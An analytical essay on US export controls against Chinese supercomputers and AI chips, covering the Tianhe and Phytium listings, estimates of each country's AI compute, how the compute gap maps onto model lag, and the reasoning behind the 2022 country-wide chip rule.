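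In February 2015 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put the National University of Defense Technology (NUDT) and the supercomputing centres in Changsha, Guangzhou and Tianjin on the Entity List. *Addition of Certain Persons to the Entity List* (2015) stated that NUDT had built Tianhe-1A and Tianhe-2 from American processors and boards, and that the machines "are believed to be used in nuclear explosive activities". BIS published no evidence for that belief, though it was plausible given China's need for nuclear simulation. The Tianhe machines also had ordinary scientific users, and the listing cut off the supply of American parts for both uses.

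BIS promised to consider each licence application to supply the four Chinese institutions on its merits, whereas it would presume against applications to supply the seven people and firms in Pakistan and the United Arab Emirates that it listed on the same day. The rule was fairly mild on paper, but the Commerce Department stopped Intel technology from reaching the Chinese institutions. As a result, NUDT could not make the widely expected upgrade of Tianhe-2 to newer Xeon Phi chips.

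### Chinese replacements

NUDT designed its own accelerator, the Matrix-2000, and began replacing the Xeon Phis with it. In September 2017 the work was about a quarter done, and engineers expected to finish by November, according to HPCwire's *China's Tianhe-2A will use proprietary accelerator* (2017). The upgraded machine would have a peak speed of 94 petaflops. The listing seems to have delayed NUDT by about two years, after which it no longer needed Intel for that part of the machine.

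After 2015, NUDT also tried to get around the listing by buying goods under the name Hunan Guofang Kei University, using four addresses that the Bureau of Industry and Security had not listed, according to the bureau's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List and Revision of an Entry* (2019).

Meanwhile another Chinese machine, Sunway TaihuLight in Wuxi, had taken first place in June 2016, reaching 93 petaflops with 40,960 processors from a design centre in Shanghai. The dates don't fit well with the frequent claim that TaihuLight proves the embargo backfired. It appeared only sixteen months after the listing, and a new processor takes longer than that to design. TOP500's *China tops supercomputer rankings with new 93-petaflop machine* judged that the embargo probably had not changed TaihuLight's timetable, because its builders already planned to use the Chinese chips. The embargo did strengthen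 the case for more such projects. In a 2016 briefing for the US Energy Department, Dongarra summed up the Chinese approach since the listing as "Anything but from the US".

TaihuLight performed better on Linpack, the test used for the TOP500 ranking, than on much scientific work. On HPCG, a benchmark closer to that work, it reached 0.371 petaflops, or 0.4% of its Linpack speed, while Fugaku reaches nearly 4% of its own. TaihuLight led four TOP500 lists before an IBM machine overtook it in 2018.

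China's best computers then disappeared from the rankings. In *A Deep Dive On China's “LineShine” All-CPU, Exaflops-Class Supercomputer*, Morgan (2026) estimates that Sunway's successor, OceanLight, was running by about March 2021 and reached 1.22 exaflops. He puts a prototype of NUDT's Tianhe-3 at 1.3 exaflops in October 2021. The American Frontier went into production in May 2022 at 1.19 exaflops. If these figures are right, China passed an exaflop more than a year before the United States, and the TOP500 never recorded it. The Chinese figures are less certain than submitted results because they rest on information that China let leak to American specialists.

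Fear of more sanctions is a likely reason for the silence. An entry on the list names a machine's site, builder and processors, which is much of what an official would need to write an Entity List notice. BIS was already monitoring China's exascale work in 2019, when it named NUDT and two other organisations as the leaders of that work.

### Phytium

Tianhe-3 used processors from Phytium, a chip company in Tianjin. A Washington Post investigation, which the University of Colorado Boulder (2021) republished, traced where those chips came from and where some went.

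The Tianjin city government, the National Supercomputing Center in Tianjin and a state-owned electronics group founded Phytium in August 2014. The National University of Defense Technology (NUDT) ran the supercomputing centre. Six months later the US Bureau of Industry and Security added both NUDT and the centre to its Entity List, but a listing did not then cover companies that a listed organisation partly owned, so Phytium could keep trading. It sold processors for servers and video games. Eric Lee, a researcher at the Project 2049 Institute, a think tank near Washington, said its executives wore civilian clothes but were mostly former NUDT officers.

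Phytium had no factory, and it was legal for foreign companies to help it design and make its chips. Its engineers needed chip design software, which almost every Chinese chip designer got from two Californian companies, Cadence and Synopsys. Alchip, a Taiwanese firm, did the last stage of the design and placed the orders with TSMC, which made the chips near Taipei.

Some of the chips ended up at the China Aerodynamics Research and Development Center in Mianyang, which a PLA general directs. The United States had listed the centre in 1999 for its missile work. In 2016 the centre unveiled a computer capable of about a petaflop, and in later papers its scientists named Phytium's 1500 and 2000 series as the processors. Those papers do not mention hypersonic weapons. The Post based its account of that use on former American officials and Western analysts, many of them anonymous. The centre does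 a great deal of hypersonic research, but the exact use of the chips there is less well documented than their presence.

A hypersonic missile flies at more than five times the speed of sound. Its designers need a shape that stays in the air without too much drag or overheating, and the best shape depends on the missile's speed, altitude and angle. They calculate the airflow around one shape, adjust the shape and repeat, for hundreds or thousands of configurations. Testing them all physically would cost too much and take too long. Iain Boyd, who studies hypersonics at the University of Colorado, said that without supercomputers the work could take a decade.

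Boyd was comparing having a supercomputer with having none. Under an export control, the designers would still have older or slower machines, and they could spread the work over several computers, because each configuration is a separate calculation. The delay would be much shorter than a decade, though nobody in the Post's account estimated it. Computing was also not the only bottleneck. By 2021 China had fielded a hypersonic weapon and the United States had not, although it had plenty of supercomputers. Mark Lewis, a former director of research at the Pentagon, attributed the American lag to a lack of urgency.

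The suppliers said they had no reason for suspicion. Phytium had signed an agreement with Alchip that its chips were not for military use, and TSMC said it knew of none of its products going to the military. Alchip's assurance is hard to accept, because in 2018 the company advertised its work with China's National Supercomputing Center, three years after that organisation's listing. But a manufacturer could not have identified the use from the design, because the processor for an office server was the same product as the one for the Mianyang computer. Mark Li, an analyst at the investment research firm Sanford Bernstein, argued that TSMC had no justification to give its shareholders for refusing legal business, and that politicians should decide whether to block such sales.

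On 8 April 2021, BIS added Phytium, two Sunway chip designers and four more supercomputing centres to its Entity List, this time with a presumption that it would refuse licences. Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, said in the US Department of Commerce's *Commerce Adds Seven Chinese Supercomputing Entities to Entity List* (2021) that supercomputing was vital for developing "many – perhaps almost all – modern weapons", and gave nuclear and hypersonic weapons as examples.

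The American government had used the foreign direct product rule against Huawei, which extends American controls to goods that factories abroad make with American technology. The listing did not apply that rule to Phytium, and a source told Bloomberg that Phytium could still buy from TSMC, according to Caixin Global's *US adds 7 Chinese supercomputing companies to export ban list* (2021).

TSMC stopped taking Phytium's orders within about a week, though it reportedly planned to complete the earlier ones. Alchip also halted production while it was still asking its American lawyers whether the rules covered the chips at all, so the risk of a violation was much of the reason for stopping. Phytium had accounted for 39% of Alchip's revenue the year before, and Alchip warned that its sales might fall by as much as a quarter, the Taipei Times (2021) reported. Alchip's shares lost more than a third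 of their value in days.

Phytium had to supply its server customers from a stockpile of 7-nanometre chips, which no Chinese factory could yet make in bulk, but work on its supercomputer continued. The Tianhe-3 prototype that Morgan describes was running six months after the listing, and he thinks NUDT finished the full machine in December 2023, with a speed of about 1.57 exaflops. Specialists who spoke to the South China Morning Post had expected the listing to slow Chinese supercomputing but thought it might have little effect on military technology.

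### Did denial help or hurt China?

Zhao Lijian said in 2021 that American pressure would only make China more determined to innovate by itself. LineShine is the best evidence for that view. It is housed at the Shenzhen centre, one of the seven organisations that the US Bureau of Industry and Security listed in 2021, and work on its hardware began two years later. The Shenzhen Cloud Computing Center built it, and the Bureau's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2021) gives that name as an alias of the same centre. Dongarra told Ling (2026), in *China's LineShine beats US El Capitan in Top500 supercomputer rankings*, that China could match existing technology or perhaps improve on it despite the controls.

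LineShine has 45,360 processors. Each runs at 60.3 teraflops in 64-bit arithmetic, not far behind an H100, but at about a quarter of an H100's speed in 16-bit arithmetic. The machine uses about 17% more electricity than El Capitan for the same amount of Linpack arithmetic. If the chips were made in China, that is a modest penalty for a country without access to the best factories. Dongarra reports that the builders have not named the manufacturer or the process. Morgan says Huawei helped design the processor.

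Tianhe's published uses are civilian. They include climate forecasting, a search through ten trillion possible drug compounds, and a 10-billion-cell simulation of the airflow around a whole aircraft. Missile designers use similar airflow calculations.

The opposing view is that China would have wanted its own chips in any case, and that denying it foreign chips made its own more expensive and worse. TaihuLight's processors were on the way before the 2015 listing and Phytium dates from 2014, which supports the first claim. Morgan supports the second, describing OceanLight and Tianhe-3 as hot, bulky and presumably expensive because their makers had to use older manufacturing processes. He adds that a state that wants to design nuclear weapons and military aircraft will pay for such machines.

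Both views are probably right, but about different buyers. A government can build one very large computer at almost any price, and a weapons laboratory may need only one. If only a tenth of a poor factory's chips work, the laboratory can throw the rest away, but a company that sells servers can't afford to. Phytium lost its manufacturer within days of being listed. American officials justified the listings by citing nuclear and hypersonic weapons, but commercial customers who needed good chips cheaply and in large numbers had the most to lose.

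## Counting AI chips by country, and whether the count measures power

Few owners of AI data centres enter them in the TOP500 list, so researchers have to count a country's AI compute by searching public records, measuring buildings in satellite photographs and working back from chip sales. Every method puts the United States well ahead of China, but its estimated lead ranges from about twofold to more than fiftyfold, depending on what researchers count. People also disagree about how much a lead of any size matters.

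### Public records

The United States is usually said to have 75% of the world's AI compute and China 15%. These figures come from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which covers about 500 machines that came into use between 2019 and early 2025. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues ran automated web searches, read company announcements and TOP500 entries, and looked up each machine's chips, owner and location. To be included, a machine had to stand on a single campus and have at least 1% of the speed of the world's fastest when it opened. To estimate compute, they multiplied the number of chips by their rated speed.

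Pilz and colleagues estimate that their list covers only 10 to 20% of the world's capacity. It has about half of Meta's machines and none of Apple's, and it covers governments better than companies because governments publish more. One new entry can noticeably change a country's share. China's share rose to about 40% at the start of 2022 and then fell, but the researchers are unsure whether the change was real or came from gaps in the list. They trust the country shares more than figures for single companies because they could check the shares against other data.

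The size of the American lead also depends on the unit. The 75% and 15% shares compare speeds in 16-bit arithmetic, a lead of five to one. In H100-equivalents, the American machines on the list came to 850,000 and the Chinese ones to 110,000, a lead of nearly eight to one. The researchers based that conversion on each chip's speed with the shortest numbers it supports, so presumably more of the Chinese machines had chips without a fast 8-bit mode.

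Many later papers repeat the 75% figure, but they use the same data and so add no new evidence. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) separately estimate in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* that the United States has more than 70% of the compute in use. In Freedom Frequency's *America and China* (November 2026), Dan Wang, a writer on China, put the American lead at roughly seven to one.

### Satellite photographs

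Huawei has built one of China's largest AI data centres at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated its compute by buying high-resolution overhead photographs and counting and measuring the cooling units on the roofs. Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so the cooling equipment indicates how much power the computers below can draw. One group of buildings had so few cooling units that it probably held no powerful AI chips. Four other buildings had enough cooling for 286 megawatts.

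They then worked out which buildings were running. In one photograph, water vapour seemed to be rising from a cooling tower. In others, the fans had coloured ghost images, which appear when a fan moves while the satellite is recording. They concluded that three of the four buildings were in use.

Because a photograph doesn't show what is inside the racks, Cottier and Bye inferred the chips from their estimates of Huawei's sales. They assumed that a chip goes into service four months after its sale and that each building holds whatever Huawei was selling at the time. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) also assumes that about 76% of the racks are occupied, the reported rate for the district. This gives about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. At 0.76 H100-equivalents for each 910C, the site has an estimated 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% confidence interval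 of 36,000 to 141,000.

Horinger has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. At the top of the range, the figure would be about 12%. Two other Chinese sites probably match Horinger or slightly exceed it. Epoch AI projects that Horinger will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028, when another building opens.

The method works best for large, new buildings whose locations are already known. It would miss a few hundred chips in an ordinary office block, and it could not distinguish Huawei's chips from smuggled Nvidia ones.

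### What China makes and what it has

America's lead is much larger when measured by chip production. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper, puts China's output of AI chips at 1 to 4% of America's in 2025 and 1 to 2% in 2026. "America's" output here must mean chips that American companies design, since TSMC makes most of them in Taiwan. Other estimates compare Huawei with Nvidia alone. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* projects that Huawei will produce 4% as much compute as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) also gives a figure of about 4%.

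Huawei's main shortage is high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI processor. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in usable memory to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028 as Chinese factories learn to make this memory. But over the same period, Nvidia's lead in computing power per gigabyte of memory would grow from nearly threefold to ninefold. Multiplied together, the 2028 figures imply that Huawei would produce about 1% as much computing power as Nvidia.

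China makes 1 or 2% of the chips but has 15% of the compute because much of its stock is American. Chinese companies bought Nvidia chips before the controls, bought slower models that the rules allowed, and smuggled others. In *AI and the American Dream*, Feith (2026), of the Hudson Institute, another Washington think tank, gave the Senate an estimate of between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents smuggled into China by the end of 2025. The median was 660,000, about a third of everything China had. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) say in *No Red Flags* that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up there. At about 1.25 kilowatts each, that would be enough power for 1.2 million H100s.

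If 660,000 is a third of the total, China had about 2 million H100-equivalents, or 13% of the world's 15 million. Global Times' *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026) reports the Chinese government's own count, 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. If this is 16-bit speed, as is usual in Chinese statistics, it comes to 1.6 million H100-equivalents, or 11%. This count may be lower because the government doesn't know about all the smuggled chips or doesn't want to count them. Still, the estimates of 11, 13 and 15% are fairly close, given that they come from different kinds of evidence.

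China's AI computing capacity reached 2,185 exaflops in June 2026, up 177% from a year earlier, according to ServerNews' *Китай рассчитывает вчетверо увеличить вычислительные мощности для ИИ к 2030 году* (2026), a Russian report on the official figures. The government wants about four times as much by 2030. Hart (2026), in *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030*, puts the target at 9,800 exaflops and the planned investment at $532 billion over five years. Udinmwen (2026), in *A massive Chinese AI infrastructure push may lock Nvidia and AMD out*, describes a $295 billion plan for a national network of data centres that would run mostly on Chinese chips.

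The target of 9,800 exaflops is about 10 million H100-equivalents, less than the world already had in January 2026. At its late-2025 rate, Nvidia would ship that much in less than a year. Quadrupling by the end of 2030 requires growth of less than 40% a year, far slower than China's recent pace. The planners are either being cautious or expecting chips to remain scarce.

### Electricity

China's clearest advantage is its power supply. China generated a third as much electricity as the United States in 2000 and nearly two and a half times as much in 2024, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) calls this imbalance the "electron gap" and argues that it could help China narrow the American lead in AI.

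A country with plenty of electricity can use inefficient chips. Horinger's computers draw about 170 megawatts, or 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, about 70% more than a real H100. But electricity can't replace chips, and Phillips-Robins and colleagues think China already has enough electricity and land for every chip it can plausibly make.

American companies can buy the chips, but a new power source took five years on average to connect to the American grid in 2023. The Carnegie paper models a 100-megawatt American data centre and finds that opening a year late would cost about $550 million over its life, while a doubling of electricity prices would cost $441 million. Electricity usually costs less than a tenth of an AI data centre's revenue, so getting power soon matters more than getting it cheaply. Pilz and colleagues expect power to become the main limit on the largest machines, which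 would need about 9 gigawatts each by 2030 if past trends continued. So China's electricity could narrow the gap if American growth stalls for lack of power, or if China obtains many more chips.

Some analysts compare countries by the electrical capacity of their data centres, which makes China look stronger in AI computing than it is. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, tracked more than 1,000 Chinese sites and found over 24 gigawatts of capacity, compared with 56 in the United States. By this measure the American lead is only 2.3 to one, but the totals include buildings full of ordinary servers. Earlier published estimates of China's capacity differed by a factor of 15.

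### Hosting, owning and using

A count of chips by location shows which government can tax, inspect or switch off the machines, but not who owns or uses them. Phillips-Robins and colleagues give the example of a Microsoft data centre in Kenya. Kenya could regulate it, but would depend on foreign companies for the chips and the models. Even within one country, the owner and the user may differ. Epoch AI lists SpaceX's AI business as the owner of Colossus 1 and Anthropic, a competitor, as its user.

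For China the difference is large. Chinese companies will rent about 1 million H100-equivalents in data centres abroad in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027, according to the South China Morning Post's figures in ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026). The 2026 figure is nearly half of China's official count of what it has at home. The forecast predates the American rule of 19 November on chips for such data centres, so the 2027 figure may be too high.

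American hardware also helps Chinese developers reach customers. Bresnick (2026) points out in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* that anyone can run a published Chinese model in an American company's data centre. An American official could count the chips in that data centre as a national asset even though they help spread a competitor's software.

National totals also combine the compute of companies that do very different things. Google alone holds about a quarter of the world's AI compute, more than all of China. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates OpenAI's share at 1.7 million H100-equivalents, close to the estimates for China as a whole, and concludes that most AI compute probably goes to something other than the most advanced models. (OpenAI published only the power of its data centres. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*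 explains the conversion, which assumes that OpenAI's chips match the mix Nvidia sold each year.)

### The comparison with oil

*Compute is a Strategic Resource*, a paper from the think tank the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), argues that compute, like oil, is scarce, concentrated, controllable and useful to both the economy and the armed forces. OpenAI reportedly spends nearly ten times as much on compute as on salaries, and Nvidia's best chip costs three times as much, after inflation, as its predecessor did five years earlier. Oil gave the Allies a major advantage in the Second World War, when Germany had little of its own and the United States had cut off oil exports to Japan. Advanced chip production is even more concentrated than oil production was then.

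Phillips-Robins and colleagues compare countries that host data centres with OPEC, the oil exporters' group. They think a group with even a single-digit share of the world's compute could do real harm by credibly threatening to take it offline. Feith told the Senate that talent, capital, energy and data all matter in the competition with China but that compute is likely to be "the decisive factor". His best evidence is that the leaders of Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have publicly named the shortage of advanced chips as the main limit on their plans. Anthropic makes a similar case for tighter controls, though it would also gain if its Chinese competitors had fewer chips.

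All of them rely on evidence that AI models improve predictably with more compute, known as scaling. Developers measure a language model's loss, which is lower when the model predicts unseen text better. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI trained models of many sizes and found that loss was proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05. Ten times as much compute cut the loss by about 11%, and five times as much cut it by about 8%. These small cuts add up, and the pattern held over a vast range of sizes. IAPS adds charts in which models trained with more compute also score better on reasoning questions. Better engineering may explain part of that relationship, since the companies with the most chips also tend to hire the best engineers. A chart of OpenAI's own models is harder to explain that way, because their mathematics scores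 rose with compute even though one company built them all.

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, seemed to challenge this in late 2024, when its V3 model matched the performance of OpenAI's GPT-4 for about a tenth of the training cost. IAPS replies that when methods improve, companies use them to train bigger models and serve more people, so they still want more chips. It adds that companies would be selling their chips if scarcity were an advantage. These are good arguments against the idea that a shortage helps, but they don't establish how much harm it does.

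The comparison with oil is imperfect because chips keep working for years after an embargo starts, while an army burns its oil and needs more within weeks. Companies replace servers every three to six years, so a ban on new chips does its damage slowly, like a ban on new machine tools. Cutting off rented compute is closer to an oil embargo because the customer loses access by the next day.

### Turning the gap into months

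If compute decides who leads, the size of the gap should predict how far behind China is. Pilz and colleagues report that the compute used in the largest training runs grows four- to fivefold a year. Suppose a Chinese developer has one fifth of an American competitor's compute and both increase their compute fivefold a year. The Chinese developer then reaches the American's present level in one year. If the American has R times as much compute and both grow by a factor of g each year, the lag in months is 12 × ln R ÷ ln g.

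| What is compared | American lead | Lag at fivefold growth | Lag at fourfold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines on the 2025 list, 16-bit speed | 5 to 1 | 12 months | 14 months |
| Wang's national estimate, 2026 | 7 to 1 | 15 months | 17 months |
| Colossus 2 and Horinger | 14 to 1 | 20 months | 23 months |
| Output of Nvidia and Huawei | 25 to 1 | 24 months | 28 months |

The calculation works fairly well for the hardware itself. Horinger reached 81,000 H100-equivalents in August 2026, and Epoch AI's record of the world's largest sites stood at 80,000 two years earlier.

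The models are much closer in capability than the hardware. Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that on 3 December 2026 the best model with downloadable weights, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models on sale. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026) puts the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months. Wang estimates six to nine months for the laboratories as a whole, and Chan, who testified to a House committee in April, said several months or more. The simplest calculation predicts a gap of at least a year, but observers find one of three to nine months.

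Better methods explain a good part of the difference. A developer who trains a model later can use techniques that didn't exist when the leader trained its own. Suppose that methods improve enough each year for everyone to reach the same performance with a third of the compute needed the year before. (DeepSeek's tenfold saving came 21 months after GPT-4, which is a somewhat faster rate, but part of it came from better chips.) Useful compute then grows 12- to 15-fold a year instead of four- to fivefold, and a five-to-one lead puts the leader only seven or eight months ahead. This assumes that Chinese developers learn new methods as soon as American ones do, which is roughly true of published methods but much less true of secret ones.

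Chips rented abroad shorten the lag further. If they add nearly half to the computing power Chinese companies have at home, the lead falls from five to one to about 3.4 to one. With the same allowance for better methods, the lag is then five or six months.

Copying could account for some of the rest. In distillation, a developer sends many questions to a stronger model and trains its own model on the answers. Feith says Chinese laboratories distill American models at scale. This spares the developer much of the expensive experimentation, though nobody has measured how many months it saves. A copied model might also do better on common benchmarks than on unfamiliar work, which would fit the longer lag in cybersecurity.

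National totals may also be the wrong thing to compare. One training run needs only a small part of a country's chips, and a company can use its best ones for it. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argues for this reason that export controls affect a whole industry more than any single run. A country's best model could therefore be only a short time behind even if the country has a severe shortage of chips for serving customers and trying out ideas. The three-month figure also leaves out any models American companies have built but not released.

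The next year may test these explanations. *AI*, a newsletter post from late November (Parekh 2026), describes how Washington and the American laboratories moved that month to block smuggled chips, foreign rentals and distillation all at once. If the lag grows, those three channels probably mattered a great deal. If it stays at three months, better methods and concentrated effort are more likely explanations.

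A lag measured in months is also hard to interpret because the pace of progress changes. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), the AI evaluator METR examined OpenAI's record of how well its base models predict the company's own code. The models' prediction error, or loss, has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025, although standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown. At that rate, loss falls as much in three months as it previously did in 21, so even a lag of a few months may represent a large gap.

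The finding also complicates the argument that compute decides everything. Improvement faster than the scaling laws predict must have come partly from something besides a larger training run, such as better methods or data. But laboratories find better methods by running experiments, which take a lot of chips. If the new methods stay secret, China could fall further behind even if the compute gap stayed the same.

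### Does compute make a country stronger?

The clearest attempt to connect compute with national wealth comes from China, where the research firm IDC, the server maker Inspur and Tsinghua University publish a *Global Computing Index* that scores countries on their computing power. The 2021–2022 edition, which covered 15 countries, associated each extra point in a country's score with a 0.35% larger digital economy and 0.18% higher GDP.

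That correlation doesn't show that buying servers makes a country richer. Rich countries can afford more computers, so growth may be causing the purchases. Good universities, reliable power and plentiful capital would raise both wealth and server purchases. The index also scores how widely a country uses computing, so it partly measures the digital economy itself. Fifteen countries are too few to separate these effects. Inspur also has a commercial interest in the finding because it sells servers. Better evidence would come from countries that gained or lost compute for reasons unrelated to their economies, such as a foreign embargo.

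Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist, doubts that countries become powerful by leading in a new technology. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) he argues that general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, bring their benefits over decades and mainly to countries that spread them through the whole economy. In the late nineteenth century Germany led in chemistry, but the United States overtook its competitors by training large numbers of ordinary mechanical engineers and putting machine tools into many industries. Japan led in consumer electronics and memory chips in the 1980s, but American businesses made wider use of computers, and Japan did not overtake the United States. On this view, a count of chips is a poor measure of power unless the country also has people in ordinary firms who can use them. Ding doesn't think this favours China, which he has found to be better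 at inventing technology than at spreading it.

In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), Michael Horowitz argues that who benefits from a military innovation depends on how much money it takes and how far an organisation has to change to use it. Britain's navy pioneered the aircraft carrier but used it mainly to support battleships, while the American and Japanese navies reorganised around it. Horowitz later compared AI to the combustion engine, because both can improve many weapons without being weapons themselves. An army with plenty of chips might gain very little if it doesn't change its training and command.

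*Two Loops* (2026), a research paper for Congress from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, applies the argument to Chinese industry. It describes how Chinese factories that use AI produce data, which developers can use to improve the AI. Because published models take less compute to deploy, this cycle depends less and less on the best chips. Controls that limited training might therefore still fail to stop China from gaining an advantage in manufacturing. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* also finds that Chinese developers compete in ways other than building larger models, partly because they lack the chips.

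These are strong arguments against using the national total to measure power, but spreading AI through an economy also takes compute. A country whose office workers all use AI agents for hours a day needs many chips, and RAND expects export controls to have more effect on such widespread use than on a single training run. Counting in H100-equivalents may exaggerate the difficulty for China, because inference often depends on how fast a chip can read its memory. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* reports that Nvidia's B200 has almost twice the memory bandwidth of Huawei's 910C but more than three times its arithmetic speed.

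Feith and Ding also have different time periods in mind. If AI produces a decisive military or scientific advantage within a few years, the country with the most chips now is best placed to get it. If the gains take decades, as they did with electricity, today's chips will have been scrapped long before the result is known.

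## The 2022 American rule on AI chips, and why it covers civilian buyers

On 7 October 2022 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) barred companies from sending the most powerful AI chips to anyone in China without a licence, and said it would normally refuse to grant one. The rule applied equally to missile laboratories, hospitals and video game companies, whereas BIS had earlier blocked exports to the builders of the Tianhe computers by naming each of them.

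### The uses, the chips and the supercomputers

BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), the text of the rule, lists China's military uses of advanced computing, including faster planning and logistics, autonomous systems for radar, jamming and signals intelligence, and the design of nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles. It also cites the surveillance of Chinese citizens. BIS states all this as fact but gives few details, and the specific cases are mostly its own earlier listings of Chinese supercomputing centres and chip designers.

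The rule controlled a chip only if it scored at least 4,800 on the measure now called total processing performance (TPP) and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. The rule therefore covered chips that were both fast and easy to join into large clusters, which is what a company needs to train a large AI model.

A chip for simulating explosions could fall below the speed limit. The H100's 67 teraflops in 64-bit arithmetic give a score of 4,288, so the limit would not have covered a chip with that speed and no faster mode for shorter numbers. BIS wrote a separate control for supercomputers, which it defined as systems that can reach 100 petaflops in 64-bit arithmetic, or 200 in 32-bit, within 41,600 cubic feet. That is about the volume of a room 20 metres square and 3 metres high. Anyone who knows that a chip or another listed part will go into such a machine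 in China needs a licence, even if the part is too slow for the chip limit.

About 1,500 H100s reach 100 petaflops, so the definition also covers a medium-sized AI data centre. The upgraded Tianhe-2, with its planned peak of 94 petaflops, would fall just short.

BIS expected 1,600 more licence applications a year for chips and computers, but only five under the supercomputer control and a companion control on chip factories. It may have expected so few because those two controls apply only when the exporter knows how the buyer will use the goods.

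The rule also closed a gap in the 2021 listing of Phytium, which had left the company legally free to buy from its Taiwanese manufacturer. BIS now claimed authority over chips that foreign factories make with American technology for 28 listed Chinese organisations, including Phytium and seven national supercomputing centres. It claimed the same authority over sales of the most advanced AI chips to anyone in China.

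### Why the rule covers a whole country

The 1996 rules had set different limits for civilian and military buyers in China. BIS dropped that distinction because of military-civil fusion, China's policy of sharing technology, firms and research between its civilian economy and its armed forces. BIS argued that the policy made it "more difficult to tell which items are made for restricted end uses". It made this argument about Americans who help Chinese chip factories, but the chip controls depend on the same reasoning.

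Kot (2025), in *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race*, an Oxford thesis, develops this reasoning into a theory. It builds on the security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to make itself safer leave another less safe. Kot argues that the dilemma gets worse when states cannot distinguish each other's civilian and military uses of a technology. Other writers had mostly attributed this difficulty to the technology itself, but Kot argues that it also depends on how far a government can direct private firms and how closely the country's civilian and military industries work together. Since the 1990s, American policy had been to approve exports for civilian use and deny those that would directly and significantly help China's armed forces. American officials found this policy increasingly hard to apply as Xi Jinping's government drew companies and the military closer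 together.

Phytium is a good example of what worried American officials. Its processors went into both office servers and a missile research centre's computer, but a supplier who checked the order would have found an ordinary server company.

Other parts of the history fit the theory less well. American inspectors in the 1990s also could not tell what a Chinese buyer was doing with a computer, yet the government kept allowing exports of more powerful machines. Difficulty in telling uses apart therefore can't explain the 2022 rule by itself. Officials must also have come to fear China more, or to think that computing mattered more. Kot acknowledges that relying on a single case is a weakness and proposes further research that would control for how threatening a country seems. The thesis is also about American perceptions, so it better explains why officials thought they could no longer separate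 civilian from military uses than whether they were right.

American officials have since started distinguishing between civilian and military uses again. A rule of November 2026 exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (January 2026) introduced case-by-case licence review for Nvidia's powerful H200 chip, its equivalents and less advanced chips, on condition that the buyers and uses are not military. Either officials now accept more risk, or the uses were easier to tell apart than the 2022 rule implied.

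A better argument for covering the whole country is that a military can meet its needs with a small number of diverted chips. If a weapons laboratory needs 1,000 chips and Chinese companies buy a million a year, diverting one chip in a thousand is enough, so any system of checking buyers has to be almost perfect. But the same arithmetic is also an argument against the ban. According to the estimate Feith gave the Senate, smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. A ban that lets through that many chips can't stop a determined laboratory from getting 1,000, though it can still leave a whole industry millions of chips short.

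In *Comments on the Advanced Computing/Supercomputing IFR* (2024), researchers at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, told BIS that training a leading general-purpose model takes thousands or tens of thousands of controlled chips, so enforcement has a reasonable chance of working. A specialised model for classifying images or steering a robot takes tens or hundreds, and its developers can often use uncontrolled gaming chips instead.

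BIS seems to have moved towards the same view. When it revised the rule in October 2023, it stressed the largest models, those with "the most significant potential for advanced warfare applications". The military case for a country-wide ban therefore depends heavily on whether large general-purpose models will matter in war. If most military AI turns out to use small, specialised models, the ban mainly restricts civilians.

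### China's objection

China's government regards the military reasons as a pretext. In June 2026 its commerce ministry accused the United States of having "repeatedly abused export controls", according to Global Times' *China urges US to correct erroneous practices* (2026). After a further American rule in November, the foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that Washington had stretched the concept of national security too far and was suppressing China's high-tech industries, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Guo also objected to "long-arm jurisdiction", by which he meant that the United States applies its own law to dealings between, say, a Malaysian data centre and a Chinese customer. The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced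 semiconductors* (2026).

The objection has support outside China. Jon Bateman, an American analyst whom Kot quotes, wrote that the economic costs would be "well out of proportion to Washington's cited military and intelligence concerns". Most buyers of AI chips are civilians, so a rule that covers all buyers mostly harms them.

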